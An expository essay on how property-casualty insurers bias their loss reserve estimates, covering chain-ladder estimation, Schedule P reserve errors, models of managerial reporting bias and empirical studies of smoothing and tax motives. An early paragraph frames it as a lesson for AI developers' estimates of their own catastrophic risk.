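# How insurers bias their loss reserve estimates, and what this predicts for AI developers' estimates of their own catastrophic risk

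## What a loss reserve is and how its error comes to light

A property-casualty insurer covers losses such as car accidents, house fires, workplace injuries and lawsuits. At the end of each year, it must estimate what it will eventually pay for events that have already happened, and it records that estimate, the loss reserve, as a liability in its accounts. The insurer's managers choose the figure, and a lower one makes the company look more profitable and better capitalized. Loss reserves are therefore useful for studying how organizations estimate their own liabilities when they stand to gain from the result. Accounting and insurance researchers have worked on this since the 1970s, helped by rules that require US insurers to publish how their old estimates turned out.

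Developers of advanced AI are in a similar position. They estimate their own models' chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and a high estimate can oblige them to delay a product or pay for stronger safeguards. Nobody has decades of data on how accurate those estimates are, so the insurers' record is worth studying closely.

### Why the bill comes late

A policy usually covers events within a set period, but the insurer pays for them afterwards. An injured person may take months to report a claim. The insurer then investigates, negotiates, sometimes goes to court, and occasionally reopens a closed claim. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, give asbestosis as an extreme case, because the disease is latent and years can pass before anyone files a claim. They add that even ordinary car and home policies produce claims that take years to pay. Insurers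 use the term "long-tail business" for cover whose claims are slow to settle, such as liability insurance.

The reserve has two main parts. The first is the amount claims staff expect to pay on each reported claim. The second is an estimate for claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning that the accident has happened but the insurer has not heard of it. This second part often includes an allowance for reported claims that will cost more than the staff first thought. Most studies also count the cost of handling claims, such as lawyers' fees, as part of the reserve.

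Together these make up the largest liability of a typical property-casualty insurer. Weiss and colleagues put the share at 56 percent of all liabilities for 2011 to 2014. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, found 42.2 percent in a sample from 1992 to 2008 and gives 40 to 50 percent as the usual range in earlier work. Zhang (2014), in *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk*, puts it at two-thirds for a typical firm.

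An insurer's profit depends partly on the size of its reserve. Underwriting profit is earned premiums minus expenses and "losses incurred", which are the claims paid during the year plus any increase in the reserve. Suppose an insurer earns $100 million in premiums, spends $25 million on expenses and pays $60 million in claims, and that its reserve was $150 million at the start of the year. If managers set the closing reserve at $160 million, losses incurred are $70 million and the profit is $5 million. If they set it at $155 million, losses incurred are $65 million and the profit is $10 million. A reserve 3 percent lower doubles the profit. It also raises capital (assets minus liabilities, which insurers call surplus) by $5 million before tax. The example is invented, but *Personal vs. Corporate Goals* (Fiordelisi, Meles and colleagues, 2013) points out that real insurers' reserves are also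 much larger than their net income.

No cash has moved. If the claims end up costing what the higher reserve implied, the insurer records the missing $5 million as a loss in a later year. Under-reserving lets an insurer report profit earlier, while over-reserving delays the profit and the tax on it.

An insurer's capital matters because regulators monitor it. US regulators use two main tools, both run through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate. The IRIS ratios, in use since 1972, are about a dozen screening ratios. An insurer with four or more outside their usual ranges can normally expect closer scrutiny, and a lower reserve improves most of the ratios. Risk-based capital (RBC), which dates from the 1990s, sets minimum capital for each insurer according to its size and risks, and regulators intervene when the insurer's capital falls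 below set multiples of a control level.

### Where judgment enters

Most reserve estimates start from the chain ladder method, which assumes that claims from recent years will grow with age in the same proportions as claims from earlier years did. As an example, suppose an insurer pays all its claims in full within four years. The table shows its cumulative payments at the end of 2025, in millions of dollars, by accident year (the year in which the insured events happened).

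| Accident year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 190 | 240 | 252 |
| 2023 | 110 | 214 | 265 | |
| 2024 | 120 | 256 | | |
| 2025 | 130 | | | |

To fill in the empty corner, the actuary first works out how much payments grow from each age to the next. This growth, called a development factor, is the sum of one column divided by the sum of the column before it, using only the years with figures in both. From the first year to the second, payments for 2022 to 2024 grew from 330 to 660, a factor of 2.00. From the second to the third, payments for 2022 and 2023 grew from 404 to 505, a factor of 1.25. Only 2022 has figures for the last step, in which payments grew from 240 to 252, a factor of 1.05.

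Accident year 2025 should then cost 130 × 2.00 × 1.25 × 1.05, or 341.25. The insurer has paid 130 of that, so 211.25 is still to come. The same steps give 80 still to be paid for 2024 and 13.25 for 2023. The reserve is the sum of these three unpaid amounts, $304.5 million.

The first factor, 2.00, is an average of three ratios: 1.90 for 2022, 1.95 for 2023 and 2.13 for 2024. An actuary who believes a single large claim settled unusually early in 2024 will leave that year out, which lowers the factor to 1.92 and the reserve to $291.5 million. If instead the courts have become more generous and later years will resemble 2024, the factor is 2.13 and the reserve is $327.25 million. The two reserves differ by $35.75 million, about 12 percent of the original reserve, and three data points are too few to show which is right.

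The final factor is even less reliable because it rests on one observation, and it multiplies the estimate for every year that is still open. Raising it from 1.05 to 1.10 increases the reserve from $304.5 million to $350 million.

These swings are large because the insurer calculates the reserve by subtracting what it has already paid from an estimate of total claim payments. A modest change in the estimated total therefore produces a proportionally larger change in the reserve. *Aggregate Loss Reserve Analysis by Accounting Date* (2013), a paper in a Casualty Actuarial Society journal, describes methods of this type as often highly leveraged, especially in long-tail lines.

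Reserve estimates can differ much more on real data than on the invented triangle. In *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, Marais and Grove (2026) estimated reserves for the liability claims of a small insurer, Tennessee Farmers Mutual. A plain chain ladder gave a reserve of $4.3 million when run on payments, and $5.5 million when run on payments plus the amounts set aside for reported claims. They then smoothed the growth patterns, gave recent years more weight and pulled the factors toward a reference pattern, choosing the settings that best predicted later parts of the insurer's own history. These adjustments lowered the two estimates to $2.9 million and $2.0 million. The claims went on to cost $2.9 million. Across the four versions, the estimate of total claims varied by only 9 percent, but the highest reserve was 2.7 times the lowest. Marais and Grove hand-picked this triangle to showcase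 their method, so it doesn't indicate the typical spread, but it does show how far standard adjustments can move a reserve when data are thin.

According to Marais and Grove, actuaries rarely use chain-ladder factors without adjusting them. They drop unusual ratios, favor recent years, smooth out irregularities, borrow from industry benchmarks, and shift the whole pattern when they think settlement has sped up or slowed down. An actuary can check some of these choices against past data, but past data cannot confirm a view that the future will differ from the past. In the Tennessee example, Marais and Grove supposed that an actuary expected claims to take four months longer to settle than the data implied, which raised the reserve from $2.9 million to $4.5 million.

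The file, they note, usually contains only the final set of factors, without the reasoning behind them. This makes it hard to tell later whether a reserve was honest, because a factor of 1.92 looks the same whether the actuary sincerely thought 2024 was a fluke or someone more senior wanted a smaller number.

### Who picks the number

Eastman explains that a firm's actuaries generally recommend a range of acceptable reserves and management chooses the amount. The relevant US accounting standard for insurers, SSAP No. 55, calls for "management's best estimate", as Zhang notes. That figure may differ from the actuaries' central estimate. If the actuaries of the invented insurer above reported a range of $290 million to $350 million, its managers could record either $295 million or $340 million, since both are within the range. Choosing the lower figure would make that year's pre-tax profit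 $45 million higher.

As a check, an insurer must have its reserves certified by an "appointed actuary", who may be an employee or an outsider. Weiss and colleagues date this requirement to 1980. But the actuary certifies a number that someone else has chosen, and when the range of honest estimates is wide, the actuary could accept many different numbers.

National rules affect how much discretion managers have in setting reserves. US insurers must, with a few exceptions, record the full amount they expect to pay, even if payment is ten years off. UK regulations have allowed some discounting, according to *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves* (Veprauskaite and Adams, 2018). Discounting means recording a smaller sum now because it will earn interest before the claim is due, so UK managers have also had an interest rate to choose.

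### Schedule P and the reserve error

Outsiders can test the loss estimates of US property-casualty insurers, which they cannot do in most industries, because these insurers must file Schedule P with their annual regulatory statement. It lists the insurer's first estimate of each accident year's losses and its revised estimate at the end of every following year, for up to ten years. Actuaries call these revisions development, which is adverse when the estimate rises and favorable when it falls. Regulators, rating agencies, stock analysts and competing companies all use the schedule, according to Richard Roth's note at the start of Feldblum's *Completing and Using Schedule P* (2002).

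Researchers use it to compute the reserve error:

reserve error = incurred losses as estimated at the end of year *t* − the same losses as estimated at the end of year *t* + 5

Incurred losses here means everything the insurer has paid or expects to pay on the accident years in question. Both estimates include the amount already paid by the end of year *t*, so it cancels out, leaving only the error in the reserve. A positive error means the insurer over-reserved, and a negative one means it under-reserved. Neither term implies that the error was intentional.

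Weiss and colleagues work the sum for Nationwide Mutual, a large US insurer, using its 2011 Schedule P. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Accident year | Estimate at end of 2006 | Estimate at end of 2011 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 3,587.1 | 3,746.4 | −159.3 |
| 2002 | 5,956.8 | 5,933.3 | +23.5 |
| 2003 | 6,115.4 | 6,085.8 | +29.6 |
| 2004 | 6,339.4 | 6,263.2 | +76.2 |
| 2005 | 6,791.5 | 6,745.7 | +45.8 |
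| 2006 | 7,073.9 | 6,919.3 | +154.7 |
| All years | 35,864.1 | 35,693.6 | +170.5 |

At the end of 2006, Nationwide estimated its losses at $35,864.100 million. Five years later it estimated the same losses at $35,693.628 million, so it had over-reserved by $170.472 million, less than half a percent of its original estimate.

The table shows that Nationwide set aside too much for every accident year from 2002 on and too little for claims from before 2002. The shortfall on the old claims was about as big as the excess on the newest, so a company-wide error can hide two large mistakes that offset each other. The table also contains two quantities that are easy to confuse. The error for accident year 2006 alone is $154.7 million, while the error in the reserve that Nationwide reported at the end of calendar year 2006, which covers all the rows, is $170.5 million. Barth and Eckles (2018), in *Anatomy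 of an Error*, say that each has its own uses and warn that a mistaken definition of the reserve error has appeared in peer-reviewed work.

Dollar errors are hard to compare across companies. Eastman runs the same calculation for another insurer, ACE American, at the end of the same year, and finds an over-reserve of $1,344 million on estimated losses of $19,071 million. This error is nearly eight times Nationwide's, although ACE American's estimated losses are about half as large. To put large and small insurers on one scale, most studies divide the error by the insurer's total assets, or by its "admitted" assets, the ones that regulators allow it to count. Eastman reports that the results of earlier studies generally hold with other divisors. An error is a larger percentage of the reserve than of assets. If liabilities are 70 percent of assets and reserves are half of liabilities, an error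 of 1 percent of assets is almost 3 percent of the reserve.

The original papers do not all use the same sign for the error. Some subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means under-reserving. Eastman uses both conventions in one dissertation, reversing the sign in the chapter on executive pay to match an earlier study.

### Two yardsticks

The formula above compares the insurer's first estimate with its later estimate. A second version compares the first estimate with what the insurer has actually paid by the later date. Veprauskaite and Adams used both versions for 151 UK insurers between 1991 and 2005. The average insurer had over-reserved by 1.4 percent of assets when measured against later estimates and by 2 percent when measured against later payments.

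The gap arises because the payments version leaves out whatever the insurer still expects to pay after five years. This omission hardly matters for car insurance, since 97 to 100 percent of car liability claims settle within five years, according to an older study that Weiss and colleagues cite. For long-tail business, it makes a sound reserve look too high. Measuring against the later estimate avoids that problem, but the insurer makes that estimate too, which is more troubling for the study of bias. If managers held the figure down in the first year and are still holding it down in the fifth, the measured error is close to zero.

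Grace and Leverty's *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) tested the same set of possible motives under both definitions of reserve error and found that many earlier conclusions depended on which definition the researchers had used. A result that holds under both definitions therefore deserves more trust than one that holds under only one.

The customary five-year wait is a compromise. A longer wait gives a more accurate final figure, but each extra year removes a year of recent data from the sample. In *It's About Time*, Barth, Eastman and Eckles (2019) examined how much estimates vary at different horizons to test whether five years is appropriate. Five years may be too short for some claims. Nationwide's estimate for accidents before 2002 rose every year from 2006 to 2011, and the table gives no sign that it had stopped rising.

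Neither version separates a dishonest estimate from an unlucky one. Zhang lists late reports, inflation in the cost of settling claims, new court rulings and the limits of the actuary's model as ordinary reasons for a reserve to be wrong. Weiss and colleagues would have preferred to study only the error that managers intended, but they concede that it is not straightforward to calculate, so they use the whole error, as most of the literature does. Nationwide's $170 million might reflect caution, a wish to put off tax, or claims that turned out cheaper than expected. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to identify which insurers had something to gain from an error, in which direction and in which years, and then check whether the actual errors fit that pattern.

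## What theory says about biased self-estimates

Accounting theorists treat a biased report as a choice that managers make by weighing a gain against a cost. Suppose an insurer's managers honestly expect its unpaid claims to cost a certain amount, and they record a reserve that is lower by *b*. They gain *k* for each unit of understatement. They also bear a cost of (*c*/2)*b*², which covers the risk of detection, the trouble of correcting the figure later, and any penalties. Their net gain is:

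*kb* − (*c*/2)*b*²

The squared term makes the cost rise faster than the understatement, which makes sense if large understatements are easier to spot and harder to defend. One more unit of understatement brings a gain of *k* and an extra cost of *cb*. Managers increase the understatement until the two are equal, so they choose *b* = *k*/*c*. If *k* is 2 and *c* is 0.2, they understate by 10, and doubling *k* or halving *c* raises this to 20.

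In this model, the first unit of understatement carries almost no penalty, so even a slight motive produces some bias. Managers who gain from a higher reserve have a negative *k*, so *b* is negative and they over-reserve. Outsiders never see *b* itself, only the reserve error, which is −*b* plus any honest mistake.

### What raises the gain and lowers the cost

The gain is largest where a small change in the reserve has a big consequence. An insurer with three IRIS ratios outside their usual ranges gains a lot from a reserve change of a few million dollars that keeps a fourth inside, while a stronger company would gain little from the same change. A bonus tied to this year's profit raises *k* for the managers. Weak finances raise it too, because poor accounts can lead to a lower financial rating and drive customers away. *The Influence of Income Tax Rules on Insurance Reserves* (Bradford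 and Logue, 1999) suggests that an insurer's managers may care more about the rating agencies than about any other readers of its accounts.

The cost *c* is low when nobody can show that the reserve was wrong at the time. A manager who picks a figure near the bottom of the actuaries' range runs little risk. Late settlement also lowers *c*, since managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the insurer pays the claims. Weak review lowers it too, for instance when an actuary is reluctant to challenge the people who pay for the work.

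Wide uncertainty can also reduce what managers gain from biasing an estimate, because readers may pay little attention to a noisy figure. *Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias* points out that honest errors affect both how easily readers can identify the correct number and how informative they think the accounts are.

One estimate from outside insurance suggests that misstating accounts can cost an executive very little. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) uses corrected accounts to estimate how often US chief executives misstate earnings in breach of accounting rules. The estimated chance of detection over five years was 13.91 percent, and the average misstatement, if detected, cost the executive 8.53 percent of retirement wealth, so the expected loss was about 1.2 percent of that wealth. Choosing a low reserve within a range that the actuaries accept breaks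 no obvious rule, so it presumably costs the executive even less.

Managers may also have to learn what *c* is. *Fraud Power Laws* models a manager who doesn't know how good the monitor is. Each time the monitor misses a fraud, the manager becomes more confident that it is ineffective, and the frauds grow steeply. More intensive checking can increase fraud in this model, because the manager learns sooner that the monitor is ineffective.

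### Why the bias comes back

Under-reserving moves profit from one year to another without creating any. Suppose an insurer's new claims cost 100 every year, and it pays them all the following year. In the first year, its managers record them at 90.

| Year | True cost of new claims | Shortfall from the year before | Understatement of new claims | Losses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
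| 2 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |

In year 2 the insurer pays 100 on claims it had recorded at 90, and the missing 10 counts as a loss in that year. To report losses of 90 again, managers have to understate the new claims by 20, because understating them by 10 would only offset the old shortfall and leave reported losses at 100. In year 3 they have to understate new claims by 30. If they then stop, reported losses jump to 130 in year 4. Reported losses over the four years add up to the true total of 400.

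Under the cost formula above, showing the same improvement each year costs managers four times as much in year 2 as in year 1, and nine times as much in year 3. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2019) models managers who report repeatedly and whose cost rises with the square of the bias accumulated in the balance sheet. In the model, managers who have exaggerated heavily have a stronger incentive to reverse the bias.

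Beyer and colleagues fitted their model to US companies from 1990 to 2016. On average, the variance of the noise in reported figures was 45 percent of the variance of the real shocks to earnings, and investors treated an extra dollar of reported earnings as about 60 cents of real earnings. The noise includes distortions from the accounting rules themselves as well as manipulation.

Long-tail business postpones the reversal. Suppose the insurer pays claims five years after the accident year instead of one. Managers can understate each year's new claims by 10 and report losses of 90 for five years, because none of the old claims has come due. At the end of year 5 the reserve is 50 too low, which is 10 percent of the 500 in unpaid claims, whereas the insurer in the table was 30 percent short by year 3. In year 6 the insurer pays the claims from year 1 and has to report the 10 it left out, so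 managers have to understate new claims by 20 to report 90 again.

Growth delays the problem further. If new claims start at 100 and grow by 10 percent a year, and managers always understate them by 10 percent, then in year 6 the new understatement adds about 16 to reported profit while the shortfall from year 1 subtracts 10. Profit is still overstated by about 6. All this assumes managers don't update old estimates as their claims staff learn more.

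The delay varies a lot by type of insurance. Bradford and Logue calculated that payment took an average of 1.6 years for car liability, 3.1 for workers' compensation and 6.3 for medical malpractice. More recent US tax rules show a similar contrast. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-13* (2026) lists the factors that insurers use to discount unpaid claims for tax. These factors keep changing for as long as payments are expected to continue beyond the current year. For claims from 2025, they reach their final value in 2027 for damage to cars and in 2041 for workers' compensation.

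### Why suspicious readers do not stop it

Investors and regulators know that managers have reasons to shade their figures. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explained why managers may do so even though they cannot systematically fool an efficient market. Some economists had concluded that managers who could not fool the market would not bother.

Stein's managers raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for example by selling assets too early or spending too little on keeping customers. Outsiders see the earnings but not the borrowing. They use the earnings to forecast the company's future, after subtracting the amount of borrowing they expect. The managers take that subtraction as fixed. It will be the same whatever they do, so an extra dollar of earnings still raises the share price. They stop borrowing when the last dollar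 costs next year's earnings:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the fraction of their own shares that managers will sell at the current price, and *α* is the weight investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. The formula gives the most that managers will give up in next year's earnings to show one more dollar today. If they sell no shares now, it reduces to 1 + *r*, which is the most the company should give up. If *r* is 10 percent, *π* is 10 percent and *α* is 0.5, managers will give up as much as $1.83, when the company should give up no more than $1.10.

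In equilibrium investors guess the borrowing correctly, but the company still bears the cost. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides end up worse off because neither can trust the other. Both would prefer no borrowing and no suspicion, but if investors expected no borrowing, managers would have a reason to start. The problem is worse when managers care more about the current share price, perhaps because they fear a takeover or need to issue shares. It is milder in a young biotechnology company, where current earnings are a poor guide to the future.

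The borrowing in Stein's model wastes real investments, while under-reserving changes only the accounts. *Module 4*, Jiang's (2025) lecture notes from Duke University, gives a version that fits accounts better. It is the model at the start of this section with *k* equal to 1. Suppose readers expect every insurer to understate its reserves by 10. An insurer that expects to pay 100 reports 90, and readers correctly add the 10 back. If it reported 100, they would assume that it expected to pay 110 and think it weaker than it is. So every insurer understates by the same amount, and the bias leaves managers worse off without misleading anyone. Jiang comments that this result does not seem to match the empirical findings.

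Readers can correct the figure exactly only if they know what the managers want. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) dropped the assumption that readers know this. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen 2015) sets out their model, in which managers maximize *xP* − (*c*/2)*b*², where *P* is the share price and *b* is now the amount by which they overstate earnings. Only the managers know *x*, which measures how much they want to raise the price and is negative if they would prefer a lower price for now. If the price rises by *β* for each extra unit of reported earnings, managers choose *b* = *βx*/*c*.

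Readers can subtract the average bias, but they can't tell how far a particular manager's bias differs from the average. They therefore react less to every report, including honest ones:

*β* = *σ*ᵥ² / (*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₙ² + (*β*/*c*)²*σ*ₓ²)

The three variances measure uncertainty about the company's value (*σ*ᵥ²), noise in what managers know about that value (*σ*ₙ²), and uncertainty about managers' aims (*σ*ₓ²). Suppose managers know the value exactly (*σ*ₙ² = 0), and *c* and *σ*ᵥ² are both 1. If readers know the managers' aims (*σ*ₓ² = 0), *β* is 1, so a dollar of extra reported earnings adds a dollar to the price. If *σ*ₓ² is 1 instead, *β* falls to about 0.68.

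Managers don't necessarily benefit from being able to bias their reports. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, they benefit on average only if *σ*ₓ² is larger than the square of the average *x*, which means that readers must be quite unsure which way managers want to bias their reports. If readers know that managers want to look strong, they discount the reports heavily, and managers would be better off if they couldn't bias them.

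Telling readers about managers' motives can also increase the bias. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains that readers who understand the motives react more strongly to the report, so managers gain more from each unit of bias. Better information about the company has the opposite effect, because readers rely less on the managers' report. By this reasoning, publishing more claims data should reduce the bias in reserves, while publishing managers' bonus terms could make reserves both more informative and more biased.

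### Why incentives can point either way

Outsiders often have good reason to be unsure whether an insurer wants a lower reserve, which improves profit and capital, or a higher one, which postpones tax. Bradford and Logue calculated how much an insurer gained in tax by adding one dollar to its reserve. In 1981 the extra dollar cut that year's tax by 46 cents and raised the next year's by the same amount. At an after-tax interest rate of 8 percent, the later payment was worth about 43 cents, so the gain was 3 cents. In 1986 insurers knew that the tax rate would fall from 46 to 40 percent the next year, and the gain rose to 7 cents. It was 4 cents or less in every year from 1976 to 1994 except 1986 and 1987. The tax motive is therefore usually weak, but it strengthens at known dates, which makes it easier to test.

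An insurer that wants to smooth its income would set a lower reserve in bad years and a higher one in good years. The effect of price regulation is less clear. Eastman describes two studies that made opposite predictions for insurers whose prices the state strictly controls. Nelson (2000) expected them to under-reserve, to persuade regulators that they could charge less, while Grace and Leverty (2010) expected them to over-reserve, to show that they needed to charge more.

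An insurer can have several of these motives at once, and its *k* is their sum. A profitable company with a large tax bill and a generous bonus plan might report a reserve close to the honest figure because the two motives cancel out. An average error near zero is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The table shows the direction of error expected from each main motive, with honest mistakes included for comparison.

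| Motive | Predicted error | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise profit or a bonus | Under-reserving | Insurers whose managers gain most from profit under-reserve no more than others |
| Smooth income | Under-reserving in bad years, over-reserving in good ones | Errors are unrelated to profit before the reserve adjustment |
| Postpone tax | Over-reserving, most of all before a tax cut | Over-reserving does not rise before a known cut, or is just as high at insurers that owe no tax |
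| Avoid regulatory action | Under-reserving, concentrated near the limit | Insurers near the limit under-reserve no more than equally weak insurers away from it |
| Hide weakness from customers and rating agencies | Under-reserving that increases with weakness | Weak and strong insurers with similar business have similar errors |
| Win higher regulated prices | Over-reserving | Errors do not rise with the share of business under strict price control |
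| None (honest mistake) | Either direction, shared by insurers with similar business | Errors follow each insurer's own incentives |

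## Statistical studies of profit targets, taxes and regulated prices

Most statistical studies of reserve bias share one design. Researchers collect the reserve errors of many insurers over many years and test whether the errors rise and fall with each insurer's motives. The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how much the error changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same:

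reserve error = *a* + *b* × motive + *c* × controls + year effect + insurer effect + remainder

If the motive is the insurer's tax rate, a positive *b* means that insurers over-reserve more when their tax rate is higher. The controls usually include the insurer's size, its growth and its share of long-tail business. The year effect removes anything that affects all insurers at once, such as a jump in inflation. The insurer effect removes lasting differences between companies, so that the regression compares each insurer with itself in different years. Honest mistakes end up in the remainder, and they don't bias *b* unless they are correlated with the motive.

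In the dissertation *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Investment Income of Property/Casualty Insurance Companies*, Zhang (2014) used this design on 11,210 annual observations of 1,533 US insurers from 1996 to 2007. The average insurer in the sample had assets of $770.5 million, and the dollar effects from Zhang given below are for an insurer of that size.

### Smoothing profit

The earliest tests were simpler and compared how much insurers' reported claims costs varied from year to year with how much the same costs varied after correcting for reserve errors. Anderson (1971) found that the reported costs of 36 insurers varied less than the corrected costs from 1955 to 1964. Smith (1980) found no statistically significant difference for nine large car insurers from 1955 to 1974, and called the overall evidence for deliberate smoothing "not convincing", partly because the tests ignored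 other motives such as tax.

Weiss (1985) used a regression to study car liability insurance from the 1950s to the 1970s. Her profit measure was the combined ratio, which is claims and expenses as a share of premiums, corrected for the reserve error. According to Zhang, insurers under-reserved more when this ratio was worse, as expected if they were smoothing profits. Inflation and interest rates also had significant effects, so some of the error came from economic changes that managers didn't control.

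Grace (1990) studied the same type of insurance from 1966 to 1979. She assumed that managers want to maximize cash flow after tax while keeping profit reasonably steady. She measured the pressure for steady profit by the insurer's average net income over the previous three years as a share of premiums. Insurers with high past profits under-reserved more, which she took as a sign that they were trying to match those profits. According to Zhang's earlier paper, Grace found that reserving helped to reduce tax bills before 1972, while from 1972 to 1979 reserve errors were related to profit smoothing and changes in inflation as well as to taxable income.

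In 2012, Grace and Leverty pointed out a weakness in her measure. After three good years the fourth may also be good, in which case the insurer has no need to under-reserve. Zhang also offers an innocent explanation for her result. High profits give an insurer the capital to expand, so it may cut prices or accept riskier customers, whose claims later cost more than expected.

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2003), in *Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings*, tested the more specific idea that managers particularly dislike reporting a loss. An insurer heading for a small loss could trim its reserve enough to report a small profit. If many do this, insurers that report small profits should be under-reserved compared with those that report small losses, and Beaver and colleagues found that they were. Across all insurers, reserve adjustments raised profit most at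 those with small profits and lowered it most at those with the highest earnings.

Public companies and mutual insurers (those owned by their policyholders) both appeared to manage reserves to avoid reporting losses, while privately held companies did not. Mutual insurers have no share price, so protecting the share price can't be the whole motive. The pattern appeared at both healthy and distressed insurers.

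Zhang's data show the same bunching. Reported net income fell between zero and 5 percent of assets in 56 percent of observations. After Zhang removed the reserve error, only 28 percent fell in that range, and the jump in the number of insurers just above zero disappeared. The wider spread is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the corrected figures include news about claims that nobody had when the accounts were drawn up. That news would spread out the corrected profits even if every insurer had been honest, but it would not produce a jump at zero in the reported profits.

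Later studies disagree about loss avoidance. According to Zhang, *Political Cost Incentives for Managing the Property-Liability Insurer Loss Reserve* (Grace and Leverty, 2010) also found that insurers with small profits under-reserved more than insurers with losses. But *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, which the same researchers published in 2012, found no such effect. Eastman reports their explanation that they controlled for a wider set of motives than Beaver and colleagues had, and so isolated loss avoidance more directly.

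That explanation is plausible, since an insurer that barely makes a profit is often financially weak, and weak insurers under-reserve for other reasons. But weakness doesn't easily explain a difference between insurers with profits just above zero and those just below, because the ones just below are, if anything, weaker and should under-reserve more. The 2012 result shows that the finding is fragile, but it doesn't rule out that insurers under-reserved in order to report a profit.

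Eastman also describes a study by Berry-Stölzle, Carson and Song (2016), which found that independent insurers smoothed more through their reserves than insurers that belong to a group. Insurers in a group can also move profit between companies by reinsuring each other, which independent insurers cannot do. This is evidence that the smoothing was deliberate, because there is no obvious reason for honest mistakes to depend on whether an insurer has another way to move profit.

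### The circularity problem

Most of these tests compare the reserve error with a profit figure that already includes that error. Zhang shows why this matters using an invented insurer that wants to report a profit of $100 million every year. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Profit without the reserve error | Reserve error | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
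| 3 | 115 | +15 | 100 |

Reported profit never changes, so a researcher who compares it with the reserve error finds no relationship, even though the insurer manipulated its reserve in two of the three years.

Weiss and others avoided this by adding the error back, which gives the profit in the second column. The errors then correlate perfectly with this profit. But an honest insurer could produce the same table if it expected to earn $100 million each year, then underestimated its claims in year 1 and overestimated them in year 3. Anderson had warned in 1971 that comparing the error with a figure that contains it "virtually guarantees" a correlation.

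The size of this false correlation is easy to work out. Profit without the error equals reported profit plus the error. If the errors are honest and unrelated to reported profit, a regression of the error on this sum gives:

*b* = variance of error / (variance of error + variance of reported profit)

If the two variances are equal, *b* is 0.5 even when insurers do no smoothing. Zhang's estimate for underwriting profit was 0.48, meaning that the average insurer over-reserved by 48 cents for each extra dollar of underwriting profit, but arithmetic alone could produce an estimate of that size.

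Beaver and colleagues grouped insurers by reported profit, which creates a different distortion. An insurer that honestly underestimates its claims reports a higher profit, so under-reserved insurers tend to fall into the higher-profit groups. This could explain a gradual rise in under-reserving as profit increases, but not a sudden change at zero profit. It would also make the highest earners the most under-reserved, but Beaver and colleagues found the opposite. Their results are therefore harder to attribute to arithmetic than those of the earlier studies.

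Zhang tried to avoid the problem by using investment income, meaning interest, dividends and gains on assets the insurer has sold. The loss reserve doesn't enter this figure, but a manager who wants steady total profit has reason to over-reserve when investments do well and under-reserve when they do badly. Zhang found this pattern, although the effect was small. When investment income rose by 1 percent of assets, or $7.7 million, the average insurer over-reserved by an extra $0.39 million, which hid about 5 cents of each extra dollar.

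The effect differed greatly between types of insurer. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, over-reserved by about 28 cents for each extra dollar of investment income, while the effect at stock insurers, which are owned by shareholders, was close to zero. Zhang suggests that mutual managers face less outside monitoring and can't easily raise capital, so they store money in the reserve during good years. Policyholders may also want the insurer they own to be cautious, in which case the extra reserve may serve them well even though it departs from the honest estimate.

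A rise in inflation could also explain the link by affecting both investments and claims, but the year effects remove changes common to all insurers. Good investment results might lead an insurer to accept riskier customers, which would produce under-reserving and hide some of the smoothing. To check this, Zhang looked separately at claims from earlier accident years, which this year's choice of customers can't affect. The link with those claims was mostly insignificant for the whole sample but held for mutual insurers, so the case for smoothing is stronger for mutuals.

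When Zhang also added gains on assets that insurers still held, the link with the reserve error disappeared. This is what we would expect if managers were smoothing reported net income, which excludes those gains. Investment income is less circular than underwriting profit, but managers can still influence it by choosing when to sell an asset and record the gain.

### Postponing tax

Over-reserving postpones tax because US insurers deduct increases in their loss reserves from taxable income. The gain is usually small, but the tax reform of 1986 briefly made it larger.

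The reform cut the tax rate in 1987 and again, to 34 percent, in 1988. It also required insurers to discount their reserves for tax purposes, so they could deduct only the present value of future payments. A transitional rule called the "fresh start" let them write down their existing reserves to present value without paying tax on the difference.

Suppose an insurer had overstated old claims by $100, with a present value of $80, and had deducted the full $100. If it corrected the reserve soon after the change, it had to add only $80 back to its taxable income, and the remaining $20 was never taxed. Congress anticipated this and denied the benefit for increases made in 1986 to reserves for older claims. Bradford and Logue explain that insurers could still gain by overstating claims on policies written in 1986, or if they had overstated older claims in 1985 or before.

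Studies of actual errors mostly support a tax motive. Grace found more over-reserving at insurers with higher taxable income, while Petroni (1992) and Browne, Ma and Wang (2009) found no significant relationship. Grace and Leverty's 2012 study found that insurers raise reserves for tax purposes. In Zhang's sample, insurers over-reserved by about $0.3 million more for each additional percentage point in their tax rate, although the effect was significant only in some versions of the regression. A ten-point difference would imply about $3 million, or 0.4 percent of assets. Stock insurers accounted for this effect, and mutual insurers showed no significant response to tax. The pattern for investment income is the reverse, so pooling the two types can hide a motive that is strong in one of them.

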